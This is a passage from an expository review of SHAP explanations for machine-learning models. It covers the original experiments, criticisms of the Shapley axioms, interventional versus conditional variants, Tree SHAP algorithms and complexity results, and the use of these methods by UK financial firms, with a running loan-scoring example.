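Lundberg and Lee tested how many times Kernel SHAP must query a model before its estimates stabilise. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. They compared Kernel SHAP with Shapley sampling and LIME, repeating each estimate 200 times at every sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than Shapley sampling for the same accuracy, particularly with a form of regression that favours short explanations. LIME's estimates could differ a lot from the Shapley values, and in the 2016 version of the experiment some had the opposite sign. Two trees are a small test, and because LIME was not designed to estimate Shapley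 values, the comparison with it shows only that the methods measure different things.

They also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide credit in two stories. In the first, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between a patient's fever and cough. The score would have been 5 with only one of the symptoms and 0 with neither. In the second, 52 people divided $5 that three men had earned together. The group received a dollar for each question its best scorer answered correctly, and the men had answered 5, 4 and 0 correctly. The Shapley values are 1 point for each symptom, and $3, $2 and nothing for the men. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

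The comparison used the most common answer in each group, which hides how much people disagreed. The second story is also about sharing money, the kind of problem Shapley devised his rule for, so agreement there is not very surprising. The first story shows that a feature's share may reveal little about the effect of changing that feature. SHAP credits the cough with raising the score by 1 point, but removing the cough would have raised the score from 2 to 5.

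The last experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits. For 20 random images of an 8, each method selected up to 20% of the pixels to erase in order to shift the network's output towards 3. Erasing the pixels selected by methods closer to Shapley values shifted the output more. This is better evidence that the scores reflect the network's behaviour, because it does not depend on people's intuitions, but it covers only one network and one kind of change.

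### Whether fairness axioms suit explanations

The axioms describe a fair way to share a payoff, but an explanation may need something else. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) direct much of their criticism at additivity. They quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two" [symmetry and dummy]. Being able to add the values of two games is convenient for a proof, but it is hard to say why an explanation should have this property.

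Their main example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If the features are 2 and 50, the output is 100 and SHAP credits each with 50. Replacing either with its average would make the output zero, so in that sense they matter equally. But adding 1 to the first feature would raise the output by 50, while adding 1 to the second would raise it by only 2. The shares don't show that difference, because they are equal whatever the two values are.

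Kumar and colleagues also consider dropping additivity. A method could then give irrelevant features no credit and divide the credit equally among the rest, so in a linear model a feature with a tiny effect would get as much as one with a huge effect. They acknowledge that additivity seems necessary for useful attributions in linear models, so their argument is strongest for models in which features interact.

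They also object that Shapley values can mislead when used as advice. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, while the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. A reader may take this as a reason to raise x further, but any change would lower the score.

People also tend to explain an event by citing a few causes that distinguish it from some alternative. Kumar and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the credit among all three conflicts with this preference. But Shapley values still partly reflect the preference.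 For a beetle with both mutations, they are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation.

Covert and colleagues defend the Shapley value by comparing it with the alternatives. Removing one feature at a time can give almost no credit to a group of correlated features that matter a lot together, and the Banzhaf value does not divide the whole prediction among the features. They conclude that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation, but accept that the choice between its efficiency axiom and the Banzhaf alternative may depend on the use. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions the efficiency axiom, arguing that importance need not add up when features interact.

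Others keep the framework but relax an axiom. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) drops symmetry and averages only over orders that fit what is known about cause and effect. If steady income helps people keep their debts low, income has to join before debt, and the loan applicant gets 30 points for each. The same division served as a counterexample to the 2017 theorem, but here the causal order gives a reason for it. Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

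A more basic problem, which *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves, is that even exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to a feature that is relevant. To see how an irrelevant feature can get credit, suppose we change the loan model so that everyone with steady income scores 80, and low debt raises the score from 20 to 30 only for people without steady income. For an applicant with both, debt makes no difference, but the Shapley value of low debt is 5, the average of the 10 points it adds when it comes before income and the 0 it adds when it comes after.

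One could reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, and that the 5 points are a share of the difference in score from an applicant with nothing. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that it is hard to find a meaning for the numbers that would not mislead people making decisions. It also cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko's assurance that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. This is true of a feature that never changes the output in any coalition, such as home ownership in the original loan model. But an applicant with steady income who applies it to her own case would wrongly conclude that her debts had affected her score.

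## What it means to remove a feature

A Shapley value compares a model's output with and without a feature, but most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP therefore has to put something in place of each missing feature, and the choice changes how much credit every feature gets.

### Three ways to fill the gap

Let x be the applicant, S the coalition of features that SHAP treats as known, and R the remaining features. The simplest option is a single baseline b, one reference case that supplies all the missing values:

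v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The earlier loan calculations did this with a baseline applicant who had no steady income, low debt or home. A different baseline gives a different explanation. Compared with a homeowner who has steady income but high debt and scores 50, our applicant scores 30 points higher, and low debt gets all 30. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this flexibility as useful. For example, a lender who has turned someone down can choose a baseline of the same age, so that age, which the applicant can't change, gets no credit. But there is often no obvious baseline to choose.

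Interventional SHAP averages over many reference cases, the background data, which usually come from the training data. It keeps the applicant's values for the known features and copies the rest from each background case in turn:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Here E means the average, and X_R stands for the values copied from the background. Each feature's share is the average of its single-baseline shares over all the background cases.

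Conditional SHAP averages only over cases that match the applicant on the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The two averages are equal if the features are independent. If they are correlated, knowing one feature changes what we should expect of the others, and only the conditional average accounts for this.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to calculate, they approximated it with the interventional one, assuming that the features are independent. SHAP's definition and its usual calculation therefore gave different values for correlated features from the start.

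### The loan applicant among other borrowers

Suppose that half of all loan applicants have steady income, that those same applicants are the only ones who own homes, and that half of all applicants have low debt, independently of income and home ownership. The model is still 20 + 30·I + 10·D + 20·I·D, which does not include home ownership. The average score is again 45, and our applicant, who has all three features, scores 80, which leaves 35 points to divide among the features.

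| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 |
| Income | 65 | 65 |
| Low debt | 55 | 55 |
| Home | 45 | 65 |
| Income and low debt | 80 | 80 |
| Income and home | 65 | 65 |
| Low debt and home | 55 | 80 |
| All three | 80 | 80 |

The columns differ only where SHAP knows about the home but not the income. The interventional version then draws the income from all applicants. The conditional version draws it from home owners, who all have steady income. Applying the Shapley formula to each column gives these shares:

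| Version | Income | Low debt | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 22.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 10.8 | 13.3 | 10.8 |

In the conditional version, home ownership gets as much credit as income, although the model never uses home ownership. Each reveals the other, so whichever is added second contributes nothing. Low debt now ranks first, partly because half of income's credit has moved to home ownership. Low debt's own credit also rises a little. It adds 10 points on average when income is unknown and 15 when income is known to be steady, which home ownership can now reveal too.

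An applicant who saw the conditional shares might think that selling her home would lower her score, when it would make no difference. The interventional shares avoid this mistake, but to compute them SHAP has to run the model on people who don't exist. To value the home alone, it combines the applicant's home with other people's incomes, so half of its copies are home owners without steady income. To value income alone, it creates people with steady income and no home. If SHAP makes the same number of copies for each of the eight coalitions, a quarter of all the copies describe such people.

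These are off-distribution inputs, unlike any the model receives in real use, and training doesn't ensure that its outputs for them are sensible. Suppose the lender's model accidentally adds 100 points for anyone who owns a home but lacks steady income. No real applicant fits that description, so no real scores change. But interventional SHAP now gives our applicant's home 25 points, her low debt 12.5 and her steady income −2.5, while the conditional shares stay the same. A model's owner could also add such a rule deliberately to mislead an auditor.

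### The case for the interventional version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional SHAP with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. Steady income may help people buy homes, but the program's output is caused by the entries, and we can change one entry without changing the others. We should therefore measure the home entry's effect by setting it and letting the income entry vary as it normally would. Conditional SHAP instead uses the home entry as evidence about income, which confuses the entry's effect on the output with the information it gives about income.

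Their simplest example is a model that returns its first feature and ignores a second one that always equals the first. Each feature is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, the output is half a point above average, and conditional SHAP gives each feature a quarter of a point. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have used their approximation as the definition, and researchers who tried to estimate the conditional average more accurately were making SHAP worse.

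Conditional SHAP can credit an unused feature and still satisfy the dummy axiom, which gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing. Both papers point out that the axiom applies to the coalition values, not to the model. In the loan example, home ownership never changes the model's output, but knowing about it raises the conditional value from 45 to 65, so it contributes to the conditional game. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional SHAP also credited the other seven.

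They also show that the conditional average is fragile when computed directly from the data, because it relies on other cases that match the one being explained. Suppose the lender's files instead hold exact amounts for income, debt and home value, and no two people have the same figure for any of them. Once SHAP fixes any one of our applicant's figures, she is the only match. Whichever feature joins first therefore gets the whole difference between her score and the average, so over all the orders the three features get equal shares, regardless of how the model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data made all ten features' shares identical. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the shares then depend on how near a match has to be.

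Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, some of them built from smartphone sensor data, and found smaller errors with interventional SHAP. This is weak evidence, because the test was almost certain to favor that version. They defined a feature's correct share as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly what interventional SHAP computes for a linear model.

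### When the data matter more than the model

*InstaSHAP* (2025) instead uses only conditional values, arguing that the alternatives put too much weight on a model's algebraic form and too little on the statistical structure of the data. In the loan model, if we replace income with home ownership in the formula, every real applicant gets the same score as before, but interventional SHAP moves all 22.5 points from income to home ownership. That is right for someone who wants to know which entry the lender's program uses. But the two formulas are equivalent for someone studying what goes along with a high score among real borrowers, and conditional SHAP gives them the same values.

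*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which Lundberg and Lee wrote with Chen and Janizek, argues that each version suits a different purpose. For the first, being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features with both versions, then set up to ten of the top features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

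That result follows almost directly from the formula, because an interventional share in this type of model is the change in predicted log odds from setting the feature to its average. But the experiment shows that the difference is large in real loan data. Conditional SHAP directed applicants to features that were correlated with the important ones but had little effect of their own.

The second purpose is scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from patients with a blood cancer and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it keeps the wrong one, interventional SHAP gives the true cause no credit. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40, because conditional SHAP spreads credit across the group.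 Interventional SHAP gained some of the same benefit when the regression itself spread weight among correlated genes. A researcher may therefore do as well by choosing a different model as by choosing a different version of SHAP.

Chen and colleagues also see a use for conditional SHAP in detecting bias. They trained a model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. In the same way, the method might reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of correlations could also find features that stand in for an excluded one.

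Kumar and colleagues had treated the existence of two versions as a basic problem for Shapley explanations. The reply that different questions need different versions is convincing, provided whoever presents the numbers says which version they used. Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for most explanations, where the aim is to understand the model itself, as it is for a rejected applicant or an auditor.

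### Credit for irrelevant features without correlation

SHAP can credit the wrong feature for reasons other than correlation, as an earlier version of the loan model showed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* treats all combinations of inputs as equally likely, so the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP give the same values. It considers sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

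Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both features are 1, the first alone determines the output and the second is irrelevant. SHAP nevertheless gives the first feature 0 and the second 0.25. Adding the first feature before the second raises the value from 0.75, the average output, to 1. Adding it after the second lowers the value from 1.25 to 1, so the first feature's two contributions cancel.

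*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions in which Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that relying on Shapley values in high-risk domains "will inevitably" lead people to overlook important features. The proofs don't establish this, because they show only that such functions exist, not how often trained models behave like them. The *Refutation* leaves how common these functions are to further research.

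In the two-feature example, the 0.25 makes sense as a share of the difference from the average output. The zero is harder to defend, because someone reading a ranked list will probably conclude that the first feature had no effect. *Regional Explanations* raises the same concern about contributions that cancel.

Létoffé and colleagues blame the coalition values and want to keep the Shapley rule. They propose basing these values on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. If a coalition is worth 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the first feature in the example gets all the credit. But a guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of inputs, so this approach also depends on how the model treats combinations that don't occur, such as home owners without steady income. For numerical outputs, someone must also decide how big a change has to be to count.

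### The Bank of England staff simulation

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two members of the Bank of England's staff, published a simulation of how correlation between features affects explanations. It appeared in *Explainability in machine learning*, a staff blog post that gives their own views, not the Bank's. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

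They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe the whole model, and compared each ranking with the true weights. Their measure of agreement is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relationship. Over 500 runs, agreement was close to 1 with independent features. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest true weights dropped out of the top ten.

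Cickovic and Serafino's comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. It judges explanations against the simulated process that produced the data, which a fitted model need not copy. If a random forest relies on home ownership as a substitute for income, a correct explanation of the forest should rank home ownership first, even if income produced the outcome. Under their standard, that explanation would be an error. Comparing the linear regression's fitted weights with its explanations could have helped to separate errors in the explanations from differences between the model and the process, but the post doesn't make that comparison.

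The results are still a good warning to anyone who hopes to learn about the world from one model's explanations, as Lundberg and Lee did with their census example. When features are nearly interchangeable, equally accurate models may use different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no complete ranking of the features can then be both faithful to each model and stable across models.

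Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use with many features, because it requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. They suggest reporting credit for groups of related features instead. This works well for the loan. If income and home ownership count as one player, both versions of SHAP give the pair 22.5 points and low debt 12.5, and neither relies on impossible applicants. However, the explanation no longer shows which of the two features the model uses, and when many features are correlated, it can be hard to divide them into groups.

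### What SHAP values can't tell us about a model

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that such predictions can fail completely for a large class of methods.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is the efficiency axiom under another name, with the background average as the starting point. Linearity applies to models that add up a separate effect for each feature, and requires each feature to get the share it would get if its effect were the whole model. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP lacks linearity when features are correlated, as Janzing and colleagues' example of the unused feature shows.

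There are also two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some background data lie outside the range of changes in question. The second is that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 and scores 60, while the average score over the background is 40. Completeness gives her income a share of +20. Around $50,000, the score can rise with income in one model and fall in another, and both models can still give her 60 as long as their scores at other incomes bring the average to 40. Her share is +20 in both, so she can't tell from it whether a raise would help.

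Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same is possible for any feature of a larger model. For any behaviour near the case and any share, the class contains a model that has both. Using the shares to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature is therefore no better than a coin flip in the worst case. The lowest chance of a correct answer among the rising models and the lowest among the falling ones add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. A share of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

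The theorem concerns the worst case, and the models people actually train might be easier to interpret. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images.

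The test of direction treats a higher share as a sign that raising the feature will raise the output. This is unnecessarily harsh on SHAP, which compares the feature with the background. In a linear model where more income always helps, a below-average income therefore gets a negative share. If half of the applicants are below average, this reading does no better than guessing, but dividing each share by the applicant's income minus the average would give the right direction every time. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published applications use it, so the result is a fair criticism of common practice. The theorem avoids this problem because it covers every way of reading the shares, including those that take the background into account.

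The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because they behave the same everywhere. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer because only the model's behaviour at that point matters. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and running the model on many altered copies of the input. In one example, the question is whether a 5% change in ten features can shift the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 queries will detect more than 90% of such cases without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

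The loan applicant who is thinking of borrowing more can see the effect with only one query to the model, using the higher debt. Her score would fall by 30 points, while the SHAP value for her low debt was 12.5 in one version and 13.3 in the other.

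## Fast SHAP for tree models and its adoption by companies

The number of coalitions doubles with each feature, so a dataset with 79 features has about 6 × 10²³, far too many for an exact calculation. Kernel SHAP's sampling leaves random error in the shares, and reducing it takes more queries. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimates that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for its work on a kidney disease dataset with 333 features.

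Tree SHAP avoids both sampling and exponential running time, but only for models made of decision trees. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* described the algorithm in 2017, the same year SHAP appeared. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) gave a fuller account in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

### Following every coalition down a tree

Tree models usually combine many trees. Gradient boosting trains them one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Additivity, the axiom that Kumar and colleagues criticised, lets Tree SHAP explain one tree at a time, because a feature's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees.

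Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a tree that has two splits. The tree first checks for steady income and gives anyone without it 20 points. It then checks everyone else's debts and gives 50 points for high debt and 80 for low debt. Of the 100 applicants in the training data, 50 had steady income, and 40 of those had low debt.

To find the value of a coalition, Tree SHAP traces our applicant's path down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches her value. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training cases at that split that took it. The table shows the resulting weight at each leaf, or end point of the tree.

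| Leaf | Nothing known | Income known | Debt known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steady income: 20 points | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Steady income, high debt: 50 points | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income, low debt: 80 points | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value of the coalition | 47 | 74 | 50 | 80 |

Income raises the score by 27 points if it is added first and by 30 if it is added after debt, so its share is the average, 28.5. Low debt raises the score by 3 points if it is added first and by 6 if it is added after income, so its share is 4.5. The two shares add up to 33 points, the difference between the average score of 47 and her score of 80.

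Working leaf by leaf gives the same answer. Making her income known raises the weight on the 80-point leaf by 0.4 if her debt is unknown and by 0.5 if it is known, an average of 0.45. This leaf contributes 80 × 0.45 = 36 points to income's total. The 50-point leaf contributes 2.5 points and the 20-point leaf contributes −10, for a total of 28.5.

A tree may test ten different features on the way to a leaf, and those ten features form 1,024 coalitions. The Shapley formula gives the same weight to all coalitions of the same size, so Tree SHAP adds their shares together and keeps only 11 running totals, one for each size from zero to ten. It updates the totals at every split. At the leaf, it removes the features from the totals one at a time to find how much each changed the share that arrived there. It can ignore features that the path never tests, because they make no difference to that leaf.

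For T trees with at most L leaves each, M features and a maximum depth of D splits, the number of steps is proportional to T·L·2^M for the direct calculation and to T·L·D² for Tree SHAP. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, the direct calculation takes roughly 10³⁶ steps and Tree SHAP roughly 10⁸. Lundberg and colleagues reported explaining a prediction from a model of this size in 0.08 seconds.

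An older shortcut, which the software developer Ando Saabas had described in a blog post, was even faster. It follows only the applicant's path through the tree and credits the feature tested at each split with the change in the average score. Here, income gets 27 points and low debt gets 6. The shortcut uses only one order of joining, the order in which the tree tests the features.

The 2018 paper shows how the path method can go wrong. One tree predicts a risk of 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. It tests for fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms, the path method assigns 20 points to the fever and 40 to the cough. A second tree predicts the same risks plus 10 points for any cough, and tests for the cough first. The cough now matters more, and its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35, but the path method lowers its credit from 40 to 25.

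### Two modes with different answers

The method just described is Tree SHAP's path-dependent mode. Lundberg and his co-authors presented it as a way to compute the average that conditional SHAP uses. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) used a dataset of six cases to show that the method does not compute this average. The algorithm uses the proportions recorded at each split, which don't account for known features that the tree tests further down.

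The lender's tree has the same problem. Suppose only 10 of the 50 past applicants without steady income had low debt. Then 80% of all applicants with low debt had steady income. But when only debt is known, the path-dependent mode still gives both branches of the income split equal weight for our applicant, because the tree tests income before debt.

A tree that tested debt first could give every applicant exactly the same score. The path-dependent shares would still change:

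| Method | Income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests income first | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests debt first | 15 | 18 |
| Interventional, either tree | 24 | 9 |
| Conditional, either tree | 19.5 | 13.5 |

The two features swap order between the first two rows, although no applicant's score has changed. Tree SHAP's results are exact and free of sampling variability, as Lundberg and colleagues say, but in the path-dependent mode they are exact values for a game that depends partly on how training arranged the splits. That dependence is hard to defend if the purpose is to tell an applicant how the lender's model treats her.

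The interventional mode avoids the problem by comparing the applicant with one background case at a time. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) explain the method in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, which gives what they describe as the first complete proof that the algorithm works. Each coalition produces a mixed case, which takes the coalition's features from the applicant and the rest from the background case. If the applicant and the background case would take the same branch at a split, so does every mixed case. If they would take different branches, a mixed case follows the applicant only if the split's feature is in the coalition. For any leaf that a mixed case can reach, exactly one combination of the features that separate the two cases along the path leads there. The algorithm can therefore multiply the leaf's value by a precomputed fraction instead of summing over coalitions.

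Take a background applicant with neither steady income nor low debt, who scores 20. A mixed case reaches the 80-point leaf only if it has both of our applicant's values, so that leaf adds 40 points to each feature. A case with her income and the other person's debt reaches the 50-point leaf, which adds 25 to income and takes 25 from low debt. Any case with the other person's income reaches the 20-point leaf, which takes 20 from income. The totals are 45 for income and 15 for low debt, which add up to the 60-point difference between the two people. Averaging such results over all 100 past applicants gives the 24 and 9 in the table.

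This takes time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of background cases. The mode also works for quantities calculated from the model's output, such as its error on a case.

In 2019, the software used the path-dependent mode by default. Laberge and Pequignot report that it uses the interventional mode whenever someone supplies background data. Two analysts could therefore get different shares for the same prediction from the same package because only one of them supplied background data.

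### Why other models are harder

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, when features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. The SHAP values for a prediction add up to the prediction minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. For the other direction, they showed how to recover the SHAP values from a modest number of averages, each taken with different probabilities for the features.

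The average is easy to compute for a linear regression, a decision tree or a sum of trees, but #P-hard for a logistic regression that returns a probability. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast general method.

The proof uses a puzzle about dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. It constructs a logistic regression whose features record which numbers are in the first group. The model returns almost 1 if that group has more than half of the total and almost 0 otherwise. Swapping the groups turns each division in which the first group has more than half into one in which it has less, so there are equally many of each. If the average output is 0.3, then the first group has more than half in 30% of divisions and less than half in another 30%, and the remaining 40% are equal. A fast way to find the average would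 therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions to the puzzle.

Even this simple model is hard to explain exactly, because its last step turns a weighted sum into a probability. The weighted sum, known as the log odds, is linear and easy to explain exactly. Analysts can therefore explain the log odds instead, but the shares are then in a unit that few applicants would understand.

Correlation between features makes conditional SHAP values much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them can be intractable even for a model that returns one of its features, because the difficulty then lies in the data. Using the training cases as the distribution does not remove this difficulty, so a fast algorithm that makes the path-dependent mode produce true conditional values is unlikely.

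Later work found that the other versions of SHAP are often easier to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the interventional and single-baseline versions can be computed in a manageable number of steps for trees, sums of trees and linear regression, even with some kinds of correlated data. This gives companies a practical reason to use interventional SHAP, in addition to the causal argument for it.

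The same paper found that exact SHAP values are tractable to compute for an ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs into a score, but intractable for one that returns only the class that wins a vote among the trees, even with a single baseline. Computing them is also hard for neural networks with a single baseline. These are worst-case results about exact values, so they do not rule out useful approximations for particular models. But they explain why users of neural networks have to accept sampling error or the approximations of methods such as Deep SHAP.

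### Plotting thousands of explanations

When a single explanation takes a fraction of a second, an analyst can explain every case in a dataset. Lundberg and his co-authors designed the SHAP summary plot to show all of these explanations together. Each feature has its own row, and each case appears as one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that case, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. The features with the largest average absolute SHAP values are at the top.

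Lundberg and colleagues plotted SHAP values for a model that predicted death over 20 years of follow-up, trained on 9,932 people from a US health survey. Age ranked first in importance, and the colour changed smoothly from young people on the left to old people on the right. Blood pressure made little difference for most people but raised the predicted risk a lot for a minority. An ordinary bar chart of importance would have hidden both patterns because it shows only one value for each feature.

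The ranking can still hide a rare but serious effect from a reader who looks only at the top few rows. A feature that moves 1% of people by 50 points has an average effect of 0.5 points, so it ranks below one that moves everybody by a single point.

Summary plots also hide how features interact. In the larger mortality dataset of the 2019 paper, being male always raised the predicted risk, so the row for sex shows men on one side and women on the other. The plot does not make clear that the gap changes with age and is widest at 60. A dependence plot, which plots one feature's values against its SHAP values, shows some of these interactions. In the plot for blood pressure, the dots at 180 spread out vertically because that reading added more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older ones.

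To separate such effects, the Tree SHAP papers use SHAP interaction values, which assign credit to pairs of features as well as to single ones. For the original loan formula, with missing features set to 0, they assign 30 points to income, 10 to low debt and 20 to the pair, which has no entry in an ordinary attribution. The explanation becomes much longer, since 79 features form 3,081 pairs. An effect that needs three features together is still divided among pairs and single features.

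The summary plot for mortality has long tails to the right and none to the left. Lundberg and colleagues infer from this that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long. The plot is good evidence that the model's predictions follow this pattern, but not that changing a measurement would lengthen anyone's life.

Companies and hospitals can also use this speed to monitor a model after installing it. The 2019 paper applies SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction, to show which features are making the predictions better or worse. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, then simulated three years of use. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the plot of one room's effect on the error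 clearly showed when it began.

The method also exposed a temporary fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed, which is stronger evidence that it works than finding the planted fault. Its main limitations are that the true outcomes must already be known and that somebody has to look at the right plot, in this case for a model with 2,185 features.

### Boosted trees in business

Tree SHAP mattered to companies because much of their data comes in tables, with columns such as income, age or number of missed payments, and boosted trees do well on such data. In the 2019 paper, boosted trees were more accurate than linear models and neural networks on all three medical datasets. Laberge and Pequignot still described tree ensembles as the state of the art for structured data in 2022.

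Lundberg and colleagues went further and argued that boosted trees can be easier to interpret than a linear model. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and made the effect of body mass index more and more curved. The linear model began to give weight to irrelevant features, even where it was still as accurate as the boosted trees. The experiment is a fair warning against trusting a model because it is simple, but a weaker argument against readable models in general, since an analyst who suspected a curve could add a squared term to the linear model and still read it.

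The algorithm reached users through software they already had. The 2017 paper linked to public code, and by February 2018 developers had merged an implementation into XGBoost and LightGBM, two packages for training boosted trees. Guestrin, one of LIME's inventors, had introduced XGBoost with Tianqi Chen in 2016. Laberge and Pequignot say the tree algorithms played a major role in making the SHAP package the most popular tool for explaining model decisions.

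The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% were already using AI. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all the uses they reported, more than three times the share of transformers, the next most common type of model and the kind of neural network behind large language models.

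Among firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method. The most common were feature importance (a general ranking of a model's features), at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. If the 64% is also a share of firms using AI, about 57 firms used SHAP. More than half of firms used three or more methods.

These percentages are shares of firms, so a bank that runs SHAP on one of its fifty models counts as much as a bank that runs it on all fifty. They also group firms whose analysts use SHAP to find errors with lenders that show the results to customers.

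Although explanation methods were widely used, only 34% of the firms using or planning to use AI claimed a complete understanding of the AI technologies they used, while 46% reported a partial one. The Bank of England attributes this largely to models bought from other companies, and a third of all uses involved third parties. Tree SHAP needs the splits and leaf values of every tree, so it is little help with a model that its vendor keeps secret. A firm that can only submit cases and receive scores has to use slower methods such as Kernel SHAP.

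## Why explanations of the same prediction differ

A lender may get different lists of reasons for the same loan decision by running both LIME and SHAP, or by running LIME twice. Explanations differ because of random sampling, the analyst's settings, small changes to the input, and differences in what the methods measure. Extra computing time removes only the sampling error.

### Random sampling

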